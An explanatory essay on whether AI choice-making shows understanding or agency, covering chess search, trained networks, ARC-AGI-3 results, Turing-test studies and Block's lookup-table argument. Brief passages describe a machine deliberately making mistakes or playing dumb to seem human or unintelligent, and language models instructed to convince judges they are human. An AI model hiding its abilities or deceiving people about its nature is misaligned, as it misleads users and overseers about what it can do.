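# Do AI systems' intelligent-looking choices show understanding or agency?

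## How does a machine choose, and what is in question?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose chess moves, answers to questions and whole courses of action, and many of their choices look intelligent. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a system that chooses well understands what it is doing, and whether it is an agent with goals of its own. Chess has been the standard example from the start. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out how a general-purpose computer could play a tolerable game. He picked chess partly because people generally suppose that skilful play requires thinking. He wrote that success would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to restrict their concept of thinking further. Chess programs now beat every human player, and people still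 disagree about which response is right.

### A small game

The oldest way for a machine to choose is option evaluation, in which the program scores each available move and plays the one with the best score. The scores come from an evaluation function, a rule that turns a situation into a number. Shannon's example for chess counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted the opponent's total, and made small corrections for weak pawns and for the number of legal moves each side had. The king got 200 points, so losing it outweighed everything else.

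Such a score misleads if the program takes it at the wrong moment. When White's queen captures Black's, White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures. So the program has to search, which means explicitly working out what would follow from different options, several steps ahead, before choosing.

In an example game, the machine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. High scores are good for the machine and bad for the opponent.

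| Machine's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Worst case for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The +3 makes A look tempting. But the opponent picks the reply, and a competent opponent will answer A with the reply that leads to −5. Move A is therefore worth −5 and move B is worth 0, so the machine plays B. In symbols, with f for the evaluation function, m for the machine's move and r for the reply, it plays the move that achieves

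$$\max_{m}\,\min_{r}\, f(m,r).$$

To look further ahead, the program works backwards from the last positions to the first move, alternating between the maximum and the minimum. Programmers call this rule minimax.

The machine can often reach the same answer with less work. If it evaluates B first, it finds that B guarantees at least 0. It then turns to A and finds the reply worth −5. Whatever the other replies are worth, the opponent can limit A to −5 or lower, so A cannot beat B and the program drops it. In this tiny game, the program skips at most one score (the +3, if the −5 comes up first). In a chess position with 35 replies to A, it could skip 34 of them, along with everything that would have followed from each. The order matters, because a program that started with A would have to look at all four outcomes. This shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, skips only branches that cannot change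 the value of the best move.

### Why no program tries everything

With 35 legal moves a turn, looking two turns ahead (one by each player) means considering 1,225 sequences of moves, and looking four turns ahead means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million. A modern machine can do that easily. The Stockfish project reports that version 18 of its free chess program examines over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. But every further turn multiplies the work by 35, so even that speed soon becomes inadequate.

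| Turns ahead, counting both players | Sequences | Time at 500 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 75 minutes |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 64 days |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 214 years |

Twelve turns is only six moves by each player. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves a turn and a game of 40 moves by each player, which gave him 10¹²⁰ sequences from the opening position. He thought searching them all was hopeless, and so was storing the right move for every possible position in a "dictionary", which would need roughly 10⁴³ entries.

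With pruning, a four-turn search that always examines the best moves first needs to examine only about 2,450 of the 1.5 million final positions. Even then, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so the same effort can reach at most about twice the depth. Every practical chess program therefore examines only some of the possibilities, stops well before the end of the game and relies on its evaluation function for the rest. This was true of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it is true of the much stronger programs that people run on laptops.

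### Three ways of choosing

Stockfish is the clearest current case of explicit search guided by an evaluation function. That function was once a handwritten sum like Shannon's and is now a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted in training. The project trains its networks on over 100 billion evaluated positions from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The search still resembles the one Shannon described. It generates moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches and carries the scores back to the moves that led there. A user can print the line of play it expects and check it move by move.

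A trained network can also go from position to move in a single pass. It takes a description of the board, runs a fixed series of calculations and outputs a number for every possible move at once. The program then plays the move with the highest number. The program has no built-in step for listing the legal moves, trying one out on an imagined board or considering a reply, though finding out what the network's calculation amounts to requires looking inside it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran Leela Chess Zero's network in this way in a tournament between engines. It played strong chess, reaching a rating of 2292 on the tournament's scale, but the same network reached 2858 with a search of 400 simulated continuations. By the usual formula, a gap that size gives the stronger side about 96% of the points.

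The main result of the same study is a different case, though the two are often grouped together. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on 15.3 billion moves that Stockfish had scored, and the resulting player earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The player does no search, but it does evaluate its options. It runs the network once for each legal move to predict the score Stockfish would give that move, then picks the move with the highest predicted score. A smaller version that named its move in one pass solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while a version of the same size that scored every move solved 83.3%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the scoring version's much larger supply of training examples.

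Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation does not explain these results. But in overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves tied for the top score, and because the network retained nothing from its previous move, it could switch between winning plans and fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by having Stockfish choose the move in such positions. Grandmaster-level moves can therefore come from a process that keeps no plan from one move to the next.

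Language models choose in another way, by generating text. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and developers often train it further to reason in writing and to use tools such as a web browser. Each pass through the network produces one small piece of text, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can therefore write a candidate answer, identify its faults, write an alternative and compare the two. Tools let the model act on what it writes. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a system that is asked to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, it might check the schedules, read reviews, take account of the user's past preferences and make the purchase. A language model can also search through possible options, either in prose or by writing and running a search program.

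### Performance, intelligence, understanding, agency

People make several claims about such systems that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the system performs well, which a rating or test score can settle. Calling the system intelligent is a stronger claim, usually that it would also do well at unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests for AI systems, defines general intelligence in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system can perform well without much of this ability. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, scored 97.1% on one game using software that people had built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

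As a first definition, to understand something is to grasp how it works or fits together, beyond getting right results with it. Accounts differ over whether that grasp consists in a broad enough ability or in an inner model of the thing. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the second view. It defines understanding as a relation between a system and a particular property of a particular target, which is useful whichever account one prefers. The question "Does it understand?" is incomplete until someone specifies the target and the property. A chess program might understand how a pinned piece limits its owner without any grasp of what a game is.

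An experiment with street directions shows how a model can perform well without understanding. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a model on routes through Manhattan, and it gave accurate directions 99% of the time. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* reports that when the researchers tried to assemble a map from the model's routes, it had invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal streets through a right-angled grid. Vafa concludes that the model had no real conception of Manhattan, though he says his field has no consensus on what understanding would be. In the same article, the philosopher Cheryl Chen asks that the system be embedded in the world, as a person who talks about rain is, which even a perfect map would not establish.

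Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, not merely to produce effects. A dust particle that a draught blows around a room only produces effects. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny a modest degree of agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the room's layout, checks the dust level from time to time and switches itself on accordingly, even if it traces a path similar to the particle's. They treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They note that people currently set the main goals of most AI agents. On their account, these systems can still be agents, but saying that a system is an agent is a weaker claim than saying that it has goals of its own.

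Understanding and agency are also separate questions. The vacuum cleaner has a little agency, but few people would say it understands homes. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, takes no actions beyond its predictions, so Chai and Railton don't count it as an agent, but it is still fair to ask whether it understands anything about proteins.

Some critics would rather not use these words for machines at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a dispute over the term "instrumental knowledge", which researchers coined to distinguish AI abilities from human states of mind. The critics it describes think even this term goes too far, because talking about what a system knows leads people to misjudge its limits. Their warning is sound advice about careless speech, but it doesn't settle whether a careful claim of understanding could be true.

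### Constituting and being evidence for

Checkmate constitutes winning at chess, so once the king is mated there is no further fact about whether the player has won. A fever, by contrast, is evidence of an infection. It makes infection more likely, but a patient can have either without the other, and a blood test can overturn a judgment based on the fever.

The claim that good performance shows understanding can take either form. Someone who thinks that performance constitutes understanding holds that a system which responds rightly across a wide enough range of cases thereby understands, and that nothing found inside it could show otherwise. Someone who thinks that performance is evidence of understanding holds that the behaviour points to something else, such as an inner model, which might turn out to be missing. How strongly it points depends on how easily the same behaviour could arise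 without understanding. Write U for "the system understands" and B for the behaviour; then the rule for updating odds is

$$\frac{P(U\mid B)}{P(\text{not }U\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid U)}{P(B\mid \text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}.$$

Suppose the odds that a system understands start out even. If its behaviour is ten times as likely with understanding as without it, the odds rise to ten to one. Now suppose a test contains a shortcut, a regularity that gives right answers without the ability in question, so that a system without understanding would pass nine times in ten. If a system with understanding is certain to pass, a pass raises the odds only to about 1.1 to one, even though the score is just as impressive as in the first case.

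Both sides can accept the same facts about the Manhattan result and still interpret it differently. On the evidential view, the 99% was good evidence that turned out to be misleading. A defender of the constitutive view would say that giving routes was too narrow a performance to amount to understanding, and that the model failed once the researchers asked for more. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that people in the wider debate also often disagree less about what AI systems do than about which criteria understanding has to meet. It adds that clarifying the concepts is not enough to decide whether a system understands, which also requires examining the system.

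### A case from 2026

In September 2026 ARC Prize published its tests of OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on a set of turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The scoring penalizes blind trial and error. It divides the number of actions a competent human newcomer needed by the number the system needed and squares the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. The Decoder reported that when the test came out in March, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1%.

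Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. In the second, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. It also kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a further trial, where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added combat rules and patrol movements, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize observes that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they "understand" the mechanics (the quotation marks are ARC Prize's).

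Part of the dispute is about whether to credit the performance to the model or to the whole system. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model can use and retain. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with the setting for extra reasoning switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the top score belongs to an assembled system. OpenAI had made the opposite case for an earlier model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of a game with those features on, while no leading model on the official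 leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI's case has some merit, since a human player also keeps her train of thought between moves. But then the thing that might understand is the model together with its memory software.

It is also unclear how far the result generalises. OpenAI presented Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize declined to call it AGI and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, grants that the system builds and manipulates symbolic models of its surroundings. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that outsiders do not know how robust that capability is or how the system works. More tests of behaviour, in stranger games and outside games, could show how robust it is, which would be enough for someone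 who thinks that performance constitutes understanding. Someone who treats performance as evidence of understanding would also need to know how the system works, which no one can learn from an ARC-AGI-3 score.

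## Is intelligent behaviour enough for intelligence?

Behaviourists hold that a system is intelligent if it would respond to every situation as an intelligent being does, whatever goes on inside it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes a movement that emphasised the outward side of thought and dismissed inward experience, and sometimes inner procedures as well. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block attributes part of the movement's popularity to many thinkers' fear that psychology would be unscientific if it accepted mental states that do not reduce to behaviour. The view is also convenient for judging machines, because an examiner could find out whether a machine is intelligent by talking to it.

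### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to identify which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most later versions, which people call Turing tests, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

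Typing hides looks and voices but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem with mate in one, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes thirty seconds to add the numbers and is off by 100. Turing later says that a machine playing the game well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

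Turing claimed only that success in the imitation game would be enough. He called it a very strong objection that a machine might fail because it thinks so differently from a person, but this gives no reason to doubt a machine that succeeds. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people adopt what he called the polite convention that everyone thinks. He pointed to the oral examination, which universities already used to test whether a student understood something or had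 learnt it parrot-fashion, and imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet in the same way. Asked why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. It says that "a winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as an easy contrivance, which Turing took to mean something like a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on. Turing doubted that Jefferson would say the same of a machine that could keep up answers like these.

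The reply works against anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It is weaker against someone who only wants good evidence, because people have evidence about each other beyond conversation. They know that other people have the same kind of brain and learned to talk in much the same way. An oral examination also assumes that the student hasn't seen the questions in advance, which turned out to matter a good deal.

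### Programs that pass

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at once, on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The programs' messages arrived after a delay that imitated reading, thinking and typing. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

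The researchers tested the language models GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 under two sets of instructions. In the shorter set, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some recent news. The longer set added a persona, a subdued nineteen-year-old who likes video games, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, leaves off full stops and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, with the short instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out key words and returns stock phrases.

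| Program | Judged human, all games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators who could not tell the program from the person would choose the program half the time. The actual interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person in nearly three games out of four, and ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't simply guessing. Turing predicted only that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. These interrogators were right in fewer than two-thirds of the games against GPT-4.5 and Llama, even when the models had no persona.

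It is much less clear that the interrogators were looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned style, such as a typo. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI system. One of the reasons that best predicted a correct verdict was that the witness didn't know something. The persona instructions roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's weights, so much of the score must depend on something other than the model's intelligence.

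Jones and Bergen reply that to win a game, a program has to seem more human than a particular real person, which it could not do by superficial tricks alone. This can hold only for consistent success, because ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games using only such tricks. They also concede the larger point, since they read the test as measuring how humanlike a system is. They suggest that intelligence may have seemed the main obstacle in 1950 only because machines had so little of it then.

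*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a later test in Finnish with much the same result. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model met the preregistered criterion for a pass, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges had a moderate ability to spot the machine.

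Such passes have not ended the argument about machine intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, explains why by distinguishing two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has an ordinary conversation and treats the output as she would a person's. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes for specific abilities. Rapaport thinks that language models pass with credulous judges and fail with incredulous ones. He compares a verdict to that of a television cooking contest, where the winner is the chef whose dish those judges preferred, and there is no independent standard of cooking. The judge sees only the program's output, so how the program produces it does not affect the verdict, just as people credit each other with intelligence without examining neurons. He concludes that Turing's test was always about how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence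 is.

On this reading, Turing did not propose a bad definition, but passing his test also cannot show that behaviour is enough for intelligence. Rapaport's incredulous judges still need some idea of what intelligence is, and he lists eighteen requirements, including making one's own plans, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He warns that some of his claims about what models lack may already be out of date. His claim that they only react and make no plans fits badly with the route-finder that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in ARC-AGI-3. He also objects to the absence of machinery that judges could not detect from output, for instance that models draw inferences without a dedicated reasoning module. If it doesn't matter how a program passes, a missing module can count against it only when it causes mistakes.

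### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that no behaviour, however good or extensive, is sufficient for intelligence. His view, which he called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and would still do so in any other circumstances, even though one was fully intelligent and the other not at all. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

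He built the best behaviourist definition he could, then refuted it. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test, so a machine that passes by luck counts as intelligent and one that fails for an irrelevant reason does not. A better version defines intelligence as a disposition to pass, which allows for both kinds of error.

However, the disposition still depends on the judges, who may mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style or be fooled by a mindless one. Block recalled that the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. It would be odd if whether a machine thinks depended on how gullible people are, so Block removed the judge from the definition. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a sensible reply purely in terms of behaviour, without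 tacitly relying on the idea of intelligence. He doubted that anyone could, and called this an enormous concession. On the improved definition, conversational intelligence is the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that no interrogator would think of.

Philosophers already had three standard objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that a behavioural definition of a desire has to mention the person's beliefs and other desires. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if she believes it is an ice cream and has no stronger reason to refuse. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and others who behave exactly as if they were in pain but feel none. The third objection is that a paralysed person may be in pain and do nothing.

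Block noticed that, when applied to intelligence, these objections show that an intelligent system may lack the disposition to act intelligently, but not that an unintelligent system could have it. A clever machine might decide that it is safer to seem unintelligent. Someone can fake pain without being in pain, but faking intelligence perfectly in response to anything anyone says would seem to take intelligence.

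The behaviourist can deal with the other half by speaking of a capacity instead of a disposition. Roughly, a disposition is a set of facts of the form "if input *i* occurs, the system gives output *o*". A capacity adds a condition on the system's internal state: "if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it gives output *o*". The state might include wanting to answer and having a working mouth. A paralysed thinker and the machine that plays dumb therefore still have the capacity to reply sensibly. The final definition, which Block called the neo-Turing Test conception, says that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and it avoids all three standard objections.

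### A machine that looks everything up

Block's own objection relies on an imagined machine. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who list them all, keep those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, and store the resulting list in a machine with a simple search mechanism. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

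The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. If the team did its work properly, the machine has a sensible reply to anything, and so has the capacity described in the definition. Yet it has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

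The machine is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output, where the input is the whole conversation so far. Shannon's dictionary of chess positions would have been another. Suppose an intelligent talker gives the reply *f(h)* after a conversation *h*. Because the possible conversations are finite in number, someone could in principle write out a table *T* such that

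$$T(h)=f(h)\quad\text{for every conversation } h \text{ of up to an hour.}$$

If intelligence depended only on which replies follow which conversations, the table would be intelligent whenever the talker was. Anyone who denies that the table is intelligent has to accept that something besides the pattern of replies matters. Block concluded that the other factor is the processing that produces the replies.

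He argued that the point also applies beyond conversation. Suppose that Martians had eyes like film cameras, which produced a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that. But there are only finitely many such pictures of a given size, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a response to each sequence in a table. A robot with a large enough table could then behave as intelligently as a person in every situation and still be as mindless as the typing machine.

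Block's machine also shows a gap in Turing's appeal to the oral examination. Turing contrasted sustained answers with a recording that someone switches on, but Block's machine gives sustained answers by selecting the right recording every time.

### How large the table would be

The obvious complaint is that nobody could build it. Block worked out roughly how bad the problem is. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

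$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}.$$

Storing the table as a tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, avoids much repetition. If the interrogator supplies 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has about 10⁷⁵⁰ final branches. Even if the interrogator had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, the tree would have 10¹⁵⁰ final branches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

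Block's main answer is that none of this matters to his argument. The definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so it has to hold in every coherent case, including cases that could never occur. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, an imaginary paper clip would refute the definition just as a real one would. He adds that the laws that rule out the machine are presumably physical laws about how much information fits into a given space, not psychological laws. Treating the definition as a psychological law therefore wouldn't save it either.

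His further suggestion is more relevant to real machines. People get bored in long conversations, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small stock of stored trees and some tricks like ELIZA's. He admitted that these shortcuts only delay the explosion in size.

### Does the machine prove too much?

Block argued that the lookup machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, but he denied that the same is true of every machine people make. A machine that can learn and solve problems owes those abilities to its makers in the way that people owe theirs partly to their parents, but it works out its answers itself. When the lookup machine prints a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block also said that the lookup machine would be no more intelligent if it had come into existence by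 cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would still be too elementary.

Someone might also accuse him of changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside. He answered with the example of a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and so on. Spectators take him for a genius until they learn the method, which he found in a comic book. They can stop calling him a genius without changing the meaning of "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows for performances that echo someone else's intelligence.

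Unlike the lookup machine, Jones would be exposed by further behaviour, because he cannot play brilliant chess himself. He could not keep up his play if either grandmaster left. Even his results look suspicious, because his two games are really one game between the grandmasters, so he always scores exactly one point out of two. A behaviourist can therefore say that the spectators had not seen enough. But no further question within the hour would expose the machine, so the case for calling it unintelligent has to rest on its processing, and the Jones example gives that case only limited support.

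Chauvinism is a more serious worry. If how a system works decides whether it is intelligent, a being might fail just because it worked differently from humans. Block imagined Martians with whom people trade, exchange films and share scientific journals, until psychologists on both planets discover that human and Martian minds work quite differently. He thought it would be crude prejudice to conclude that the Martians were unintelligent, and psychologism does not require that conclusion. It rules out at least one way of producing behaviour but leaves any number of others open. The lookup machine lacks a certain richness of processing, which Block guessed might involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He wished he could say more about this richness, but his argument does not depend on it, just as we can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive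 without having a theory of life. But the word "richness" gives very little help to people who want to apply the argument to a real program, whose processing is neither a bare list nor obviously like a person's.

### A condition on search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the ever-present threat of an exponential explosion of search. This suggests amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts the explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed this amendment on Block at a conference in 1978. The lookup machine would fail the amended definition because it can respond sensibly only by having an astronomically large memory.

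Block's first reply was that a limit on the method is a condition on processing, so anyone who adds this amendment has accepted psychologism, the view he was defending. That seems right, and it applies to any other amendment that limits the method.

He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If "averts" means that the required resources never grow exponentially with the length of the task, the condition may exclude people, who perhaps only delay this growth for long enough to get by. Chess programs with alpha–beta pruning certainly do no more than delay it. If delaying it is enough, some version of the lookup machine that uses fewer resources might meet the condition in a test of reasonable length.

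Finally, he objected that the condition was ad hoc because it dealt with one counterexample but not others. He imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. It could continue for another year by solving the same equations repeatedly, so there need be no explosion. Yet he did not think the computer would be doing philosophy when it worked out what a philosopher would type. In another version, much like John Searle's Chinese room, a small person who speaks only Chinese does the calculating. He admitted that he had only sketched this part of his argument.

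The charge of being ad hoc is less convincing than the rest. A system with limited memory that can reply sensibly to an unlimited variety of remarks has to exploit regularities in what people say and what they talk about, because it has no room to store each answer separately. The ability to do a lot with limited resources is a large part of what people admire in intelligence, even when they aren't thinking about lookup tables. The simulated philosopher is also a far more controversial example than the table, since a simulation that tracks every particle in a brain reproduces every pattern of cause and effect in it, at least as a description.

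### What counts as behaviour

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites beautiful love poetry but is only passing on lines that another man whispers to him. Following Wittgenstein, Ben-Yami concludes that, as far as psychology is concerned, the inner processes may be chaotic.

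Whether this succeeds depends on what "behaviour" covers. If it means only which outputs follow which inputs, the machine's behaviour cannot be at fault, because it matches an intelligent speaker's by construction. If it also covers what a speaker is doing in producing the words, then reciting and answering are different behaviour even when the sentences are identical. This broader use of the word is natural. We can know, without examining her brain, that a witness who reads out a statement her lawyer wrote is doing something different from testifying in her own words.

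On this broader meaning, though, an observer cannot identify the behaviour from a transcript alone, because she also has to know where the replies came from. Ben-Yami may well be right that the relevant fact can lie outside the speaker's head, in a prompter or a team of programmers, which would count against the view that only inner processing matters. Block's machine that arose by cosmic accident is the hard case for explaining a lack of intelligence by borrowed words, because nobody wrote its replies. Someone who still finds that machine unintelligent, as Block did, needs another explanation.

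A behaviourist's one other option is to accept that the lookup machine is intelligent. Rapaport comes close when he writes that if a program meets every criterion by "donkey work", then the donkey work is sufficient. His claim is about a judge who sees only output, and such a judge would have to pass the machine. As a claim about intelligence itself, it is consistent but hard to believe, because the machine retrieves its stored sentences in exactly the same way whether they are brilliant or gibberish.

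### From possible machines to actual ones

If Block's argument succeeds, it shows that sensible behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. Such behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence in machines that people can build. The lookup machine hardly weakens that evidence, because the physics and limited resources of our world make it impossible to build.

A complete table of replies would be too large to build even for very short tests. The games that Jones and Bergen analysed had a median of eight messages. If the interrogator wrote four of them, and each could be any of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, the table would need replies for 10⁶⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. GPT-4.5 therefore did not pass by storing every possible conversation. A trained network may well have memorised many common exchanges, but it has to produce its replies to the rest in some other way.

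ELIZA is a more practical problem for the evidence. Most remarks in a short, friendly chat are predictable, so a program with a modest stock of phrases and a convincing manner can fool some interrogators. Playing more games of the same kind only partly solves the problem. Suppose a program wins 50 games out of 100. That result is about 30 million times as likely from a program with an even chance of winning each game as from one with ELIZA's 23% chance, so an experimenter can be confident that the program is not ELIZA. But a program with better tricks and the same even chance would produce that result just as often as an intelligent one. Unexpected questions are a better way to distinguish the two, because a stock of tricks is unlikely to cover them all. In the 2025 test, the interrogators who made strange remarks or tried to override the program's instructions were the most accurate.

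A system that is not a lookup table could still work in many different ways. Deep Blue, for example, worked out its moves during the game, so an argument about stored replies does not apply to it directly. Block doubted that all unintelligent systems able to pass a Turing test would share any interesting kind of processing, so there may be no short list of mechanisms to exclude. He imagined a critic asking how he knew that people are not lookup machines themselves, and he appealed to common sense and to cognitive psychologists' experiments, which he called crude but overwhelmingly against the idea. Researchers can also study how an artificial network processes information, and they can measure and alter its internal activity far more freely than a psychologist can with a person's.

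## Does fast search through many options count as thinking?

Deep Blue took its opening moves from a stored library and chose its later moves by examining about 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996, but an improved version beat him 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Commentators disagreed about whether the machine had been thinking, even though they broadly agreed about how it chose its moves.

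### The dispute over Deep Blue

Herbert Simon said that Deep Blue did think. He spoke to a New York Times reporter after the 1996 match, and The Spokesman-Review ran the article as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon said that any computer thinks to some degree when it is selective, meaning that it has some sense of where to look for an answer. Deep Blue calculated at enormous speed, but it also evaluated positions and discarded useless lines. Simon thought people also combine calculation with selectivity, but in a different ratio. He admitted that he had been wrong in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years and expected it to get there through selectivity rather than brute force.

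The philosopher John Searle replied "Baloney" in the same article, and said he could call his pocket calculator intelligent on the same grounds. He gave his reasons at length in The New York Review of Books in 1999. He argued that Kasparov was looking at a chessboard, planning a strategy and perhaps remembering earlier matches, and that nothing like that happened inside Deep Blue. Its programmers used symbols for pieces and moves, but the same symbols could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. Searle imagined a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him strings of symbols, he looks up what to do, and he passes other symbols back. If the rules are good enough, he wins games without understanding anything about chess. Searle concluded that no computer understands chess just by running a chess program.

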